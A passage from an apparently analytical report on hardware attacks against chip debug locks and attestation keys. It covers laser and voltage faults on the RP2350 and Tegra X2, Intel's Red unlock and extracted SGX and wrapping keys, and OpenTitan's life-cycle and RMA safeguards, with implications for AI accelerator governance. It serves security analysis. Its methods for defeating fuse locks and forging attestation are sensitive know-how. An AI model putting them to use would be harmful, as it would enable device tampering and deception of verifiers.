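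IOActive's attack is different because it reads the fuses directly, without injecting a fault or defeating a lock. The team exposed the silicon and used a focused ion beam to produce images that show which fuses have been burned. IOActive (2025) says renting such a machine at a university laboratory costs around $200 an hour, or two to three times that with a trained operator. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says the attack takes several days per chip, so three eight-hour days with an operator would cost roughly $10,000 to $14,000.

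Neighbouring fuses share a metal contact, so the images show only whether at least one fuse in each pair has been burned. Raspberry Pi suggests storing every bit of a secret next to its opposite, so that each pair contains exactly one burned fuse and all the pairs look the same. IOActive's team expects that further work with the ion beam might separate the two bits, so Raspberry Pi also recommends giving every device its own keys to limit the damage if someone succeeds.

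The A4 fixes the four fault attacks with new boot code and new circuitry around the fuse memory. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the changes are in the layers of metal wiring, so earlier chips can't receive them. By then the company had sold more than half a million of its own boards with RP2350 chips. It stopped making the original version and withdrew its remaining stock from distributors. Customers who want a secure chip can buy the new version, though an owner who wants to break into its own chips has good reason to keep the old ones.

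### A laser on the override register

Plin, then an intern at the hardware-wallet company Ledger, attacked the repaired A4 chip by targeting the register that overrides the fuses. A laser pulse through the back of a chip frees electric charge in the silicon, which can change a stored bit. The hard part was finding the right bit, because the chip has about 1.37 square millimetres of logic and Plin did not know where in it the register was.

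Transistors give off a faint infrared glow when they switch. Plin ran a program that repeatedly switched bits in the register, photographed the glow, and subtracted images taken while different bits were switching. Each of the five comparisons took about 11 hours of exposure, and together they pointed to three small regions. Plin then scanned 82 square micrometres with the laser, about 0.006% of the logic area, and found two spots, 1.7 micrometres apart, where pulses turned on the bits that permit Secure debugging of one of the chip's two cores.

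Plin had to be able to run any program on the chip for this preparatory work, but not for the attack itself. For the attack, Plin locked the same chip, with secure boot on, the debug-disable flag burned and the glitch detectors at their highest sensitivity, and used only information from the debug pins. After calibration, the laser restored access in as little as 5 seconds, and the port stayed open until the next cold reset. The equipment cost about $250,000, and reaching the back of the silicon requires destructive preparation of the chip.

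The RP2350 has lock bits that stop software from changing the override register, but they did not stop the laser, which changes the stored value without going through software. Whenever the port stayed open after the pulses, the lock bits were also set, so software on the chip could no longer close it.

Yet opening the port on a chip that had started normally did not give Plin the secret. The RP2350 divides its fuse memory into 64 pages and controls access to each one separately. A permanent lock against all reading would also block the product's own software, which may need the key at startup, so the fuses leave the page holding it readable by Secure software. The startup software then applies a temporary lock, which neither software nor a debugger can loosen until the next reset. Plin had full Secure access to the processor but could not read the page because it was already locked.

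Raspberry Pi anticipated that someone might use a reset to remove a temporary lock. Its white paper explains that resetting the fuse block also resets the processors, "which ensures that soft locks cannot be bypassed". After an ordinary reset, the startup software runs and closes the page again. The reset also clears the override register, so a debugger that had gained access loses it.

Plin got around this with a repair feature called rescue reset, which restarts the chip and holds both processors in the boot code, before the product's own software runs. An engineer can use it to recover a device whose software no longer works. The debug pins accept a rescue request even if debugging is disabled. The request doesn't reveal anything by itself, but it prevents the product's software from running and locking the secret page. Plin performed a rescue reset, reopened the port with the laser and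 read the 128-bit test secret.

This recreates the reset window that MITRE describes, except that it exposes a key and has no time limit. Plin did not have to finish before the startup software closed the page, because that software was never going to run.

Plin reported the attack to Raspberry Pi in July 2026 and concludes that firmware can't fully prevent it. Firmware could monitor the override register for unexpected changes or deny the debugger access to the fuse memory. But an attacker may be able to halt the processor before the firmware reacts, and a rescue reset stops the firmware from running at all. Plin recommends extending the fuses' redundancy to the register that grants debug access.

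Another remedy is to keep the key where software can't read it. Plin's debugger could read the secret because it had the same rights as Secure software, which was allowed to read that page. Software never handles Caliptra's seed, so a debugger with the same rights should not get it either. A designer would still need to check that a fault can't open the port without triggering the step that wipes Caliptra's keys. A laser that acts on the last register before the port might bypass that step.

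### A hidden bootloader in an Nvidia chip

Fault attacks have also worked on Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip far more powerful than a microcontroller. It combines processor cores and a small GPU, and Tesla used it in Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz in infotainment systems. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues reported finding a hidden bootloader in the chip, meant for the manufacturer's testing. Fuses disabled this bootloader in the chips that Nvidia shipped.

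The team disturbed the supply voltage and made the chip run the hidden bootloader anyway. They could then run their own code with the highest privileges, and they extracted boot firmware and keys that decrypt later stages of the chip's software. The fuse lock failed much as the RP2350's did in Cullen's attack. The fuses remained burned, but the chip behaved as if they weren't. Bittner and colleagues also suggested that an attacker could attach a small implant to the board to repeat the fault whenever the device starts.

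Researchers have reopened locked debug ports on several microcontrollers, including some in the nRF52 and EFM32 families, by disturbing the chips as they power up. On a Texas Instruments chip of the kind used in the Tesla Model 3's key fob, a voltage fault opened debug access within seconds. One of the faults that worked on this chip used a function left over from manufacturing.

### From a one-dollar chip to an accelerator

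Equipment for these attacks is often much cheaper than Plin's. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, put the starting price at tens of dollars for voltage glitching and a few hundred for electromagnetic pulses. They note that one successful fault is enough if it hits a decision that other protections depend on, such as whether to permit debugging. Of the ten published attacks on car components they examined, seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four involved attacking a cryptographic calculation.

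An AI accelerator that locks its debug port with fuses has the same basic problem as the RP2350. It must read the fuses at power-on and store the result while it runs, and the designer has to protect both steps as well as the fuses. The RP2350 shows that a careful maker, with redundant fuses and glitch detectors, can still overlook one of these, and the Tegra X2 shows that Nvidia has done so in the past. Neither case shows whether a current accelerator has such a flaw, or how long it would take to find.

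Plin's laser attack would be much harder to repeat on an accelerator. Nvidia's H100 die covers 814 square millimetres, nearly 600 times the logic area that Plin measured on the RP2350, and its transistors are far smaller. Light that can pass through silicon doesn't focus to a spot much narrower than a micrometre. That was precise enough to target neighbouring bits one at a time on the RP2350, but on an H100 the same spot would cover many more transistors, so a pulse would be more likely to disturb several bits at once. Reaching the back of the silicon might be easier, because makers mount large accelerators face down, with the back on top, under the cooler.

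Plin also had advantages that an outsider attacking an accelerator would lack. Raspberry Pi publishes a detailed datasheet that includes the override register's address. Anyone can run test programs on an unlocked RP2350, and replacing a ruined chip costs about a dollar. Nvidia publishes little about its root of trust and controls the code that runs on it, and an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Ten ruined samples could cost as much as Plin's whole laboratory. A state could afford that, and might already have the design documents.

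Most of these difficulties fall on the first attacker of a chip. Breier and Hou point out that this attacker may need weeks or months to learn how a component responds to faults, whereas later attackers need only the published procedure and the same equipment. Later attackers using a laser would still have to open every chip and repeat the attack after every cold reset, which is impractical for thousands of chips. A voltage fault that a cheap implant can repeat at every start would be much more practical at that scale.

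Ordinary security risk ratings may miss this. Breier and Hou studied the three example rating methods in ISO/SAE 21434, the main standard for cybersecurity in cars. Two of them give the lowest feasibility rating to any attack that requires physical access, however weak the chip is. A key shared by a whole fleet and exposed through an open debug port therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a tested secure chip. The third method can give the same electromagnetic attack any of its four ratings, depending on who the attacker is and whether the attack has already been published. Breier and Hou warn that analysts easily overlook the car's owner, who has unlimited time with it and may want to defeat its speed limiter. An AI company is in a similar position if its own chips limit how much computation it can do.

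## Intel's factory unlock and the keys it exposed

Intel processors have several levels of debug access, and Intel reserves the highest for itself. Starting in 2017, a few outside researchers, chiefly Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, reached that level without Intel's help on several lines of cheap processors and used it to obtain successive layers of keys. On 31 March 2026 Ermolov, who works for the Russian security firm Positive Technologies, announced the extraction of a key that many chips share. It decrypts keys lost earlier, a loss Intel had played down because those keys were still encrypted.

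### Green, Orange and Red

*Intel VISA*, a 2019 conference talk by Ermolov and Goryachy, describes the levels, which they worked out from Intel's debugging software and experiments on their own machines. The level determines which parts of the chip a connected debugger can reach. Debuggers used to need a special socket on the mainboard, but on newer systems they can connect through USB.

| Level | Meant for | Main processor cores | Management engine | Microcode | Internal signals |
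|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Customers | Yes | No | No | None or some |
| Orange | Vendors, such as computer makers | Yes | On some chips | No | Some |
| Red | Intel | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |

The management engine is a small separate processor with its own Intel firmware and unrestricted access to the computer's memory. Microcode is the layer of small internal programs that a processor uses to carry out its more complicated instructions. The Red level unlocks both, along with the internal bus that carries settings to the chip's other blocks. Intel and the researchers call a chip in this state "Red Unlocked". Ermolov and Goryachy also found signs of a fourth level, White, but could not tell what it was for.

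Intel's engineers reach Red with a password. As Ermolov and Goryachy reconstruct it, a server generates a different password for each chip, and the factory burns a hash of it into the chip's fuses. To debug the chip later, an engineer logs in to the server and requests the password for its identity number. The two researchers reached Red without ever obtaining a password.

The Orange unlock was easier to get on some of these chips. A computer maker is supposed to burn its own public key into each chip and then switch off what Intel calls manufacturing mode. If the maker leaves that mode on, someone else can install their own key and use it to sign an Orange unlock. Ermolov and Goryachy say Intel told them this was a feature, not a bug.

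### In through the management engine

The researchers reached Red through flaws in the management engine's firmware that Intel released patches for in 2017. The flaws let an attacker run unsigned code in the engine. The engine has full access to the internal bus, which controls the block that sets the chip's debug level, so such code could switch the chip to Red without a password. Ermolov and Goryachy did this on a small Gigabyte desktop computer. The patches protected machines that received them, but researchers could keep using machines with the old firmware.

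The Red level gave them a view of the chip that normally only Intel has. The processors contain a logic analyser, which records electrical signals, and hundreds of switches that select which signals it records (837 on the processors code-named Gemini Lake). The analyser can capture 128 signals at a time, at about 400 million samples a second. Red is also the only level that gives access to the microcode, which handles some of the processor's most sensitive keys.

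### A locked chip with unlocked settings

Red did not immediately expose the management engine's keys. Each chip's fuses hold a 256-bit chipset key, from which the engine derives its working keys, and a private key for an older form of attestation. The Fuse Controller, the block that reads the fuses, releases both keys only while the chip is in Green. In Orange or Red it supplies a debug key instead, which can't pass attestation or decrypt anything the chip stored while locked. Caliptra's public debug seed serves the same purpose.

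Intel also foresaw that someone might unlock a chip, loosen its internal access rules, lock it again and collect the real keys. Its designers therefore tried to ensure that once a chip leaves the Green state, it can return only through a complete power-down, which also erases any changes.

In Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, Ermolov explains how this failed. A voltage fault could reset the block that stores the debug level. The chip then returned to Green but kept the changes the attacker had made in Red. Because the chip appeared locked, the Fuse Controller released the real keys. The attack needed no glitching equipment or changes to the circuit board, because anyone in Red can control the chip's built-in voltage regulator.

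This flaw is listed as CVE-2021-0146 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Intel (2021) described it as allowing "activation of test or debug logic at runtime" by someone with physical access, and scored its severity 7.1 out of 10. That description suggests a way into debug mode, but Ermolov later described leaving debug mode with the changes intact, which puts the keys at greater risk.

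The flaw affects Pentium, Celeron and Atom processors in small laptops and embedded devices (Positive Technologies, 2021). Carmakers use one of the affected Atom series in more than 30 models, according to Help Net Security's *Intel chip flaw could enable attacks on laptops, cars, medical devices (CVE-2021-0146)*.

Intel released firmware updates to make the attack harder. Ermolov's first demonstration did not work on Gemini Lake chips because Intel had permanently blocked some of the signals it used, but two Intel employees built their own demonstration for those chips. Ermolov later found another way to read the chips' fuses. He argues that removing the flaw would mean redesigning the affected block's power supply, which Intel could do only in a new product.

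An earlier flaw, CVE-2019-0090, was another way to reach the same fuses. Exploiting it required winning a race during startup, and the researchers dropped it when they found the more reliable method.

### The SGX root keys

The researchers now had the contents of the fuses, but Intel encrypts each chip's keys before burning them. The encryption protects the keys on their way to the factory, and also from someone who takes a chip apart and finds the burned fuses with an electron microscope. The next keys Ermolov extracted had the same kind of protection.

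These belonged to SGX (Software Guard Extensions), which sets aside protected areas of memory called enclaves. SGX can attest to a remote party what code an enclave is running. On 26 August 2024, Ermolov announced that both SGX root keys had been extracted. In *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, Lauverjat traces this to microcode that did not properly clear the keys.

The root provisioning key supports attestation, and the root sealing key protects data that enclaves store. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, each processor has its own pair, and Intel keeps a copy of the provisioning key in a protected data centre but not the sealing key. The processor derives a signing key from the two keys, and Intel certifies that signing key so that outsiders can check the chip's reports.

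Intel (2024) replied that the extracted key was "encrypted, not plain text". Intel said an attacker would have to break the encryption to misuse the key, and even then could affect only the one system it came from. Lauverjat, whose company sold software based on SGX, agreed that the finding did no practical damage, but pointed out that attestation on these processors now depended on the secrecy of one remaining key, the Global Wrapping Key.

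Intel had protected the management engine and SGX in much the same way. In each case, the fuses hold keys unique to the chip, encrypted under a key that many chips share.

| Key | Who shares it | Where the chip keeps it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipset key | Nobody | Fuses, encrypted under the fuse encryption key | Source of the management engine's working keys |
| Fuse encryption key | All chips of one generation | Made from values in the engine's circuits and read-only code | Decrypts the chipset key |
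| SGX root provisioning key | Nobody, though Intel has a copy | Fuses, encrypted under the Global Wrapping Key | Attestation |
| SGX root sealing key | Nobody | Fuses, encrypted under the Global Wrapping Key | Protecting data that enclaves store |
| Global Wrapping Key | All chips made from the same mask | Processor circuits | Decrypts the two SGX root keys |

A mask is the stencil from which a factory prints a chip's circuits, so a key in those circuits is a global secret.

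### The fuse encryption key

Ermolov found the management engine's shared key first. The engine's key store is supposed to let firmware use a key without seeing it. The firmware specifies a slot number, and the store passes the key in that slot directly to the encryption circuits. Marking a key as secure stops the firmware from altering it once it reaches those circuits, but Intel's developers had not marked the fuse encryption key.

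The firmware could therefore overwrite part of the key and leave the rest in place. This lets an attacker guess a 128-bit key one byte at a time. Each of the 16 bytes has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 4,096 trials instead of up to 2^128.

According to its documents, Intel left the key unmarked because the same key also decrypts the chip's older attestation key, which the engine's software has to read to use. Ermolov replies that the encryption circuits would have returned the decrypted result even with the protection on, so Intel gained nothing by leaving it off. Ermolov suspects that Intel bought the encryption circuits from another company and that Intel's firmware developers misunderstood them, but admits that this is speculation.

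Ermolov recovered and published two fuse encryption keys, one for the processors code-named Apollo Lake and one for Gemini Lake. Anyone who has the matching key and the contents of a chip's fuses can work out that chip's chipset key. Intel normally recovers from a firmware flaw by raising the firmware's security version number, which gives the engine a new set of derived keys. Someone who has the chipset key can calculate the new set as well, so no update can make that chip's keys secret again.

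Positive Technologies reports that Intel rejected these findings and declined to act on them. The firm worries most about supply-chain attacks, in which someone who handles a device during assembly or repair could plant spyware in the management engine without soldering anything. It also believes that newer Intel systems have the same weakness in their key store, although an attacker would first need a new way to run code in the engine.

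Ermolov also describes a means of access that Intel may have kept for itself. The engine's read-only code normally erases its copy of the fuse contents before other firmware runs, but it leaves the copy in place for a program called the Intel Debug Launch Module, which Intel omits from the firmware it gives computer makers. Ermolov believes Intel's engineers use the module to diagnose hardware faults, and calls it a "real backdoor" because it could give them a customer's keys. Ermolov has never seen the module, so what it does is a guess. In 2019 Ermolov and Goryachy insisted that the Red password was a debugging tool and not a backdoor. Ermolov may judge the module more harshly because Red is designed to withhold the real chipset key and the module apparently isn't.

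### The Global Wrapping Key

In 2024 Lauverjat thought that reading the Global Wrapping Key out of a processor's circuits would be orders of magnitude harder than reading its fuses, and that a software flaw that leaked the key was more realistic. Nineteen months later Ermolov announced that the key had been extracted from a Gemini Lake system. Intel (2026) responded that the work appeared to extend earlier research and again relied on old flaws to reach the Red unlock state. Intel described the wrapping key as the one that decrypts a device's own SGX key.

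This removes the main part of Intel's 2024 defence for Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh. Anyone with the wrapping key who extracts the encrypted root keys from one of these chips can decrypt them. Intel's 2026 bulletin does not repeat the argument that the keys are encrypted. Intel did not argue in either year that Red had replaced the SGX keys with debug values, as it does for the chipset key.

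Intel still describes the extraction as the researcher's claim, but it has treated the flaw as real. On 8 April 2026 it added the flaw, as CVE-2026-20709, to INTEL-SA-00609, an advisory that Intel (2022) had published on another debug flaw. Intel rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high and credits Ermolov with the research. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20709* (2026) lists the flaw under "Use of Default Cryptographic Key", a category for products that share a built-in key.

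Intel's credit is useful evidence because some readers may distrust Positive Technologies. The US government put the firm on an embargo list in 2021, and heise online cites a report that the firm was accused of helping Russian intelligence services with cyberattacks.

The other part of the 2024 defence still holds. Each chip has its own root keys, so an attacker has to extract them from every chip it wants to impersonate. This protects other people's computers but does much less for a checker, who can be deceived with the keys from a single chip. Lauverjat had warned that losing the wrapping key as well would let attackers forge Intel attestations. Intel's bulletin and advisory don't mention a forged report from a Gemini Lake chip, but an attacker with a chip's decrypted root keys should be able to produce one on any computer.

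### Intel's reply

Intel made much the same points in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It said the researchers had physical access to their machines, which were old models, lacked fixes Intel had released years before, and had flash memory that the machines' manufacturers should have protected against changes. These points are relevant to how many people are at risk.

Attackers need physical access, which rules out most criminals because they work over the internet. A dishonest owner already has that access and can also decline to install updates.

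The missing protections are a better argument. Intel asks computer makers to switch off manufacturing mode, write-protect the part of flash memory that controls access to the rest, and turn on Firmware Version Control, which stops a machine from returning to older, vulnerable firmware. Intel (2025) says that hardware enforces this last protection. A machine set up this way should resist the 2017 route into Red, even if its owner wants to use that route.

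But Intel depends on computer makers to do this, and an owner can shop for a machine whose maker didn't. Protecting a machine later doesn't help if someone has already copied its root keys, because, as Lauverjat notes, nobody can replace them. A shared key extracted from a badly configured machine is also the same key that well-configured machines use.

The shared keys also matter for machines that are fully up to date. Intel encrypted the fuses partly to defeat an attacker with a microscope. Someone who has the right shared key could destroy a patched chip, image its fuses and decrypt the result without reaching Red. Ermolov considers such imaging quite possible with the right skills and equipment, though harder than reading a chip's read-only code. An attacker may need only one chip, though imaging it would cost far more than attacking it through the debug port.

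Intel is right that the affected processors are old and cheap. It says the flaws leading to Red affect only Gemini Lake, Gemini Lake Refresh, Apollo Lake and the Denverton line of Atom server processors. Of these, only the two Gemini Lake families support SGX. TDX, Intel's newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines, is unaffected, and heise online accepts that the 2024 attack did not affect current servers. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reports that Xeon 7 will be the last processor to include SGX.

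Intel scored the 2026 flaw at 6.6 out of 10, lower than the 7.1 it gave CVE-2021-0146 on the same scale. The score is lower partly because of the privileges an attacker needs on the machine. An owner already has those privileges, so the score is a poor guide to the risk for somebody relying on the owner's chip. The car ratings that Breier and Hou criticise have the same problem. Intel plans no further fixes for these processors.

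### What a checker could still believe

A checker that receives an SGX report compares it with Intel-signed reference data. The comparison produces a status, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate", and a list of security advisories that apply to the machine. Software can accept or reject a report by its status alone, but somebody usually has to read an advisory to decide what to do about it.

After the wrapping key was exposed, Intel promised to update its attestation service. It then announced on its support forum that it had made "informational changes" to the entry for one affected processor (identification code 706A1) so that the entry refers to INTEL-SA-00609. The announcement does not mention a worse status, a revocation, or 706A8, the other processor Intel had listed as affected. INTEL-SA-00609 covers both the 2022 flaw and the new one, so a checker has to look up the advisory to learn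 about the wrapping key.

Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the updates that supported processors need for attestation. The version that runs to February 2026 includes 706A8, and the only update it requires for that chip dates from February 2024. A 706A8 machine with that update could still look up to date, unless Intel has since changed the chip's status. The same version omits 706A1, which appeared in an earlier Intel table and is now out of service.

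Lauverjat had expected Intel to do more, writing in 2024 that if attestation on these processors ever failed completely, Intel would revoke them and checkers would automatically reject their reports. Intel did update its revocation lists after TEE.fail, an academic attack that included a bot producing false reports with a genuine SGX key. Intel could see those reports and act against the key that signed them. With Gemini Lake, it has no obvious way to know which chips someone has unlocked, and revoking every Gemini Lake chip would also cut off honest owners.

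Revocation works only if verifiers use a current revocation list. A sample tool that came with the TEE.fail bot used an old copy, so it kept accepting the false reports. Intel's ordinary attestation updates can also arrive late, because Intel provides new reference values on the day of disclosure only to verifiers that request early data, and to all others twelve months later.

Some checkers are deliberately lenient. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a website about SGX attacks, gives the example of PowerDVD, which plays high-resolution Blu-ray discs on computers with SGX. Its maker couldn't expect customers to install firmware updates just to watch a film, so the program accepted out-of-date machines. The website reports that its researchers ran PowerDVD on such a machine and extracted the attestation keys.

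A checker that receives a validly signed Gemini Lake report today can conclude only that somebody has the keys of a genuine chip of that model. The chip may not have produced the report, and the software named in it may never have run. A statement in the report that debugging was off would be no more reliable, since the same stolen key could sign it. The checker would need some other reason to trust the machine, such as having had custody of it since it left the factory.

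A register of chips would limit the damage. Intel certifies each chip's signing key, so an attacker can forge reports only for chips whose keys they have extracted. A checker that knows which chips an owner has could also notice the same identity appearing in two places. But the Red route needs no soldering, so an owner who had worked it out could probably repeat it many times at a modest cost per machine.

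A regulator could reject every report from these processors and lose very little. If a shared key leaked from a widely used AI accelerator, rejecting its reports would leave the regulator without information about any data centre that used it, including those with honest operators.

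## Life-cycle states and the unlock for returned chips

Researchers extracted the chipset keys from Intel's processors by unlocking a chip for debugging, changing its settings and locking it again. OpenTitan prevents relocking by recording each change of life-cycle state in fuses. If the manufacturer unlocks a chip for fault analysis, the chip stays unlocked until it is scrapped. OpenTitan's design documents and source code are public, so outsiders can check how this works and what it depends on.

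### Eight states and four tokens

OpenTitan defines eight life-cycle states, each with a fixed set of functions. Some moves between states need a token.

| State | Purpose | Scan and other factory tests | Debug port | Software runs | How a chip enters it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | Blank chip | No | No | No | Every chip starts here |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Factory testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | From RAW with the RAW_UNLOCK token, or from TEST_LOCKED with the TEST_UNLOCK token |
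| TEST_LOCKED | Transport between test sites | No | No | No | From TEST_UNLOCKED, no token |
| DEV | Software development | No | Yes | Yes | From a test state with the TEST_EXIT token |
| PROD | Normal service, with repair access possible later | No | No | Yes | From a test state with the TEST_EXIT token |
| PROD_END | Normal service, with no repair access ever | No | No | Yes | From a test state with the TEST_EXIT token |
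| RMA | Fault analysis by the maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | From PROD or DEV with the RMA_UNLOCK token, or from TEST_UNLOCKED with no token |
| SCRAP | End of life | No | No | No | From any other state, no token |

If the fuses hold a pattern that matches none of these states, the chip treats its state as INVALID and switches everything off, so accidental damage to the fuses should not unlock the chip.

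The hardware does not accept root keys while a chip is in RAW or a test state, so factory testers have full access only when there are no device secrets to steal. This is presumably why a chip under test can move to RMA without a token.

According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the life-cycle controller, the chip stores only a hash of each 128-bit token. When somebody submits a token, the chip hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash, so an attacker who reads the fuses still doesn't have a token the controller will accept.

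The chip also allows at most 24 state changes, counting failed attempts. There are eight TEST_UNLOCKED states and seven TEST_LOCKED states, so that a chip can travel between test sites several times. A chip that has been through all of them has used 16 attempts by the time it reaches PROD, which leaves eight guesses at a token with 2^128 possible values.

### A faulty chip goes back to its maker

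Suppose a cloud company owns a server with an OpenTitan chip in the PROD state. The chip fails, the error logs don't show why, and the company returns it. OpenTitan doesn't support temporary debug access in production, so the maker has to put the chip in the RMA state to debug it.

The maker reads the chip's identification number, looks up that chip's RMA token and submits it to the life-cycle controller. The controller permanently increments the attempt counter before checking the token, so cutting the power during the check still uses up an attempt. It then hashes the token and compares the result with the stored hash three times. An attacker would have to disturb all three comparisons to get a wrong token accepted.

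The chip must also erase the owner's data. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the flash controller, the hardware wipes every data partition in the chip's flash memory and the partitions that hold secret seeds from the maker and the owner, even if software has protected them. The life-cycle controller checks three times that the flash controller has confirmed the erasure, and if a confirmation is missing, the chip stays in PROD. A chip with broken flash memory might therefore never reach RMA, even if its maker wants to examine it.

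Finally, the controller burns the new state into the fuses. OpenTitan stores the state as 20 short words, each with six possible values in a fixed order. Every value keeps the bits of the one before it and adds four more. Going from PROD to RMA changes all 20 words and burns 96 bits. The change can't be reversed, because burned bits can't be cleared. The controller then switches off all the chip's functions until the chip restarts. After the restart, the maker can use scan and the debug port and access memory directly.

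The maker can put an OpenTitan chip into RMA without the owner's signature, as long as it has the chip and the token. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* defines the owner as whoever may sign the software that the chip runs. For a change of ownership, by contrast, the current owner has to sign a release before anyone else can take over, and the maker can't sign it in the owner's place. When a chip goes into RMA, the owner is protected because the opened chip no longer holds the owner's data or uses the owner's keys.

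### Keys that change with the state

Erasing the flash memory doesn't remove the root key, which is in fuses. OpenTitan's main safeguard for that key is to mix the life-cycle state into every key that the chip derives from it. In simplified form:

key = KDF(root key, state, other inputs)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation whose output changes completely if any input changes. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* lists the other inputs for the first key in the chain: a secret built into the circuits, a hash of the read-only boot code, the chip's identification number and a value that depends on the chip's configuration or software.

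When a chip moves from PROD to RMA, the state input changes and so does the key:

PROD key = KDF(root key, PROD, other inputs)

RMA key = KDF(root key, RMA, other inputs)

The maker certified the identity that comes from the PROD key. A chip in RMA derives a different signing key, which doesn't match its certificate, so a checker should reject its reports. The chip also can't decrypt anything the owner encrypted under a PROD key. OpenTitan says this design is meant to prevent abuse by the maker. Without it, a maker could put a customer's chip into RMA, take control of its processor and use it to impersonate the customer.

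The owner's keys have a second layer of protection because they also depend on two secret seeds in flash memory, which the chip erases during the transition to RMA. The chip generates one seed at random when a new owner takes over, so that seed shouldn't appear in the maker's factory records.

The key that identifies the chip is less well protected. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the key manager describes an older version that mixed a seed from flash memory into the first derived key. The current formula adds that seed one step later, after the chip's identity is derived. The life-cycle state is therefore the only thing that separates the identity key in PROD from the one in RMA, and the value that represents PROD isn't secret.

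This matters because the RMA state also switches scan on. The life-cycle controller's documentation says hardware can still load the root key in RMA. It also warns that some controls on secrets limit only normal access, so somebody could bypass them by "abusing scan shift/capture mechanics". The warning is about chips under test, which don't have root keys yet, but chips in RMA do have them.

Someone who shifted the root key and the circuit secret out through the scan chain could calculate the PROD identity key on another computer and forge the chip's reports. OpenTitan's formula can't prevent this because it controls only what the chip calculates. The company that builds the chip has to design the scan chains to prevent it, for example by making the chip clear its key registers before scan starts.

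A maker that kept a copy of the root key could calculate the identity key from its own records, without getting the chip back, because it also chose the circuit secret. Mixing in the life-cycle state protects owners from a maker that has the repair token but not the root key, and a checker has to trust that the maker kept no copy of that key.

The code that assigns a value to each state has improved over time. lowRISC's *Entity* documents an older version in which DEV, RMA and the test states all shared one value, so moving a chip from DEV to RMA didn't change the state input. OpenTitan's *Module Definition*, a test report that includes the source code, shows a separate value for each, though PROD and PROD_END still share one.

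### PROD or PROD_END

PROD_END works exactly like PROD except that the chip can never enter RMA. The maker chooses between the two states when the chip leaves testing, before the customer receives it, and nobody can move the chip from one to the other afterwards.

The fuses themselves enforce the choice. In PROD_END, two of the 20 words already have more bits burned than the RMA pattern allows. A valid RMA pattern would require clearing eight burned bits, which neither the maker nor someone with a stolen token can do. An attacker could still try to make the chip misread its fuses, as happened on the RP2350, but would have to do so again at every start.

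The drawback of PROD_END is that the maker can't use scan or the debug port to find out why a chip failed. It has to rely on error logs, external tests and cutting the chip open. That may be acceptable for a security chip that costs a few dollars, but it is a real loss for an expensive accelerator that fails fairly often, particularly if the same state also controls scan for the rest of the chip. How to weigh this loss is partly a policy choice, but a regulator would have to make its demands before the chips left the factory.

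A checker also needs to know whether a chip is in the PROD or PROD_END state. It can't tell from the derived keys, because both states use the same value in key derivation. Software can read the state from a register, so a maker could include it in the attestation report.

The attempt limit seems to let owners lock a PROD chip in that state themselves. An owner could submit wrong tokens until the counter reached 24. The controller then rejects further attempts and, in OpenTitan's words, locks "the device into its current state". OpenTitan introduced the limit to stop guessing and doesn't present it as an option for owners.

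### Tokens and shared secrets

The safeguards on the chip don't protect the maker's list of RMA tokens. A thief with that list could unlock any PROD chip they got hold of. Each token works on only one chip, but the whole list is nearly as valuable as a password shared by a whole product line. Owners can't change the tokens after a leak, because the chip locks the fuses that hold their hashes.

RAW_UNLOCK is a global secret, like the first token on a Caliptra chip. The maker builds the token's hash into the circuits of every chip of the same design. OpenTitan's public source code omits the value, and each maker chooses its own. If the token leaked, someone who stole blank chips could test them and load their own keys, but couldn't give them a genuine identity without the maker's signature.

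OpenTitan chips all share a second secret, the key that scrambles the root key before it is burned into the fuses. The chip has to recover the root key to use it, so it can't store only a hash as it does for tokens. Intel's shared wrapping key has the same weakness, and an attacker could exploit it without using RMA. OpenTitan explains that a chip has nowhere else to keep a secret when the power is off. It suggests deriving the scrambling key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, if a maker can build the necessary circuits.

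### The fuse controller

The life-cycle controller accepts the state the fuse controller gives it at power-on and doesn't check the reading again. Like the RP2350, the chip works from copies of some fuse contents. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the fuse controller says those copies need protection too.

OpenTitan has stronger defences than the RP2350 against faults that occur while the state is being read, such as Cullen's. Its fuse controller reads the state once, then checks it twice, first in ascending address order and then in descending order. Each of the 20 words also has its own set of valid values. Cullen made the RP2350 read one word repeatedly. On OpenTitan, that word would be invalid in the other positions, so the chip should detect an INVALID state and shut down.

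Andres Meza, Francesco Restuccia and colleagues audited the fuse controller using information flow tracking, a method that follows secrets through a circuit to see where they can end up. The IEEE Computer Society reports that they found a potential leak and reported it to the project with a proposed fix. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024), a survey of research on the chip, adds that the project accepted their patch.

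The fuse controller also could not erase secrets in the way required by FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. ZeroRISC's *Tidying Up* describes how the company added this feature. A maker could use such a feature to destroy a root key before unlocking a returned chip, which would also block the scan route. OpenTitan's documented RMA procedure requires erasing only the flash memory.

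### Faults in the life-cycle controller

The most detailed public test of the life-cycle controller used *SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022), a tool that looks for dangerous faults in a circuit before manufacture. It changes the behaviour of one or more gates in the circuit's final list of logic gates, then uses a SAT solver to check whether the change would help an attacker without triggering an alarm.

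The tool tested about 300 single faults on each of the three token comparisons, and none let a wrong token through. Jumping straight to the part of the process that enters RMA took seven simultaneous faults, as the designers had intended.

The erasure command had less protection against faults than its source code specified. The designers had encoded it in four bits, 1001 for on and 0110 for off, so that an attacker would have to flip all four to cancel it. But the first and last bits are always equal, and so are the middle two. To save space, the software that turns source code into gates built two registers instead of four, so two faults could cancel the command. Nasahl and colleagues configured the software not to optimize those registers, which restored the protection to four faults.

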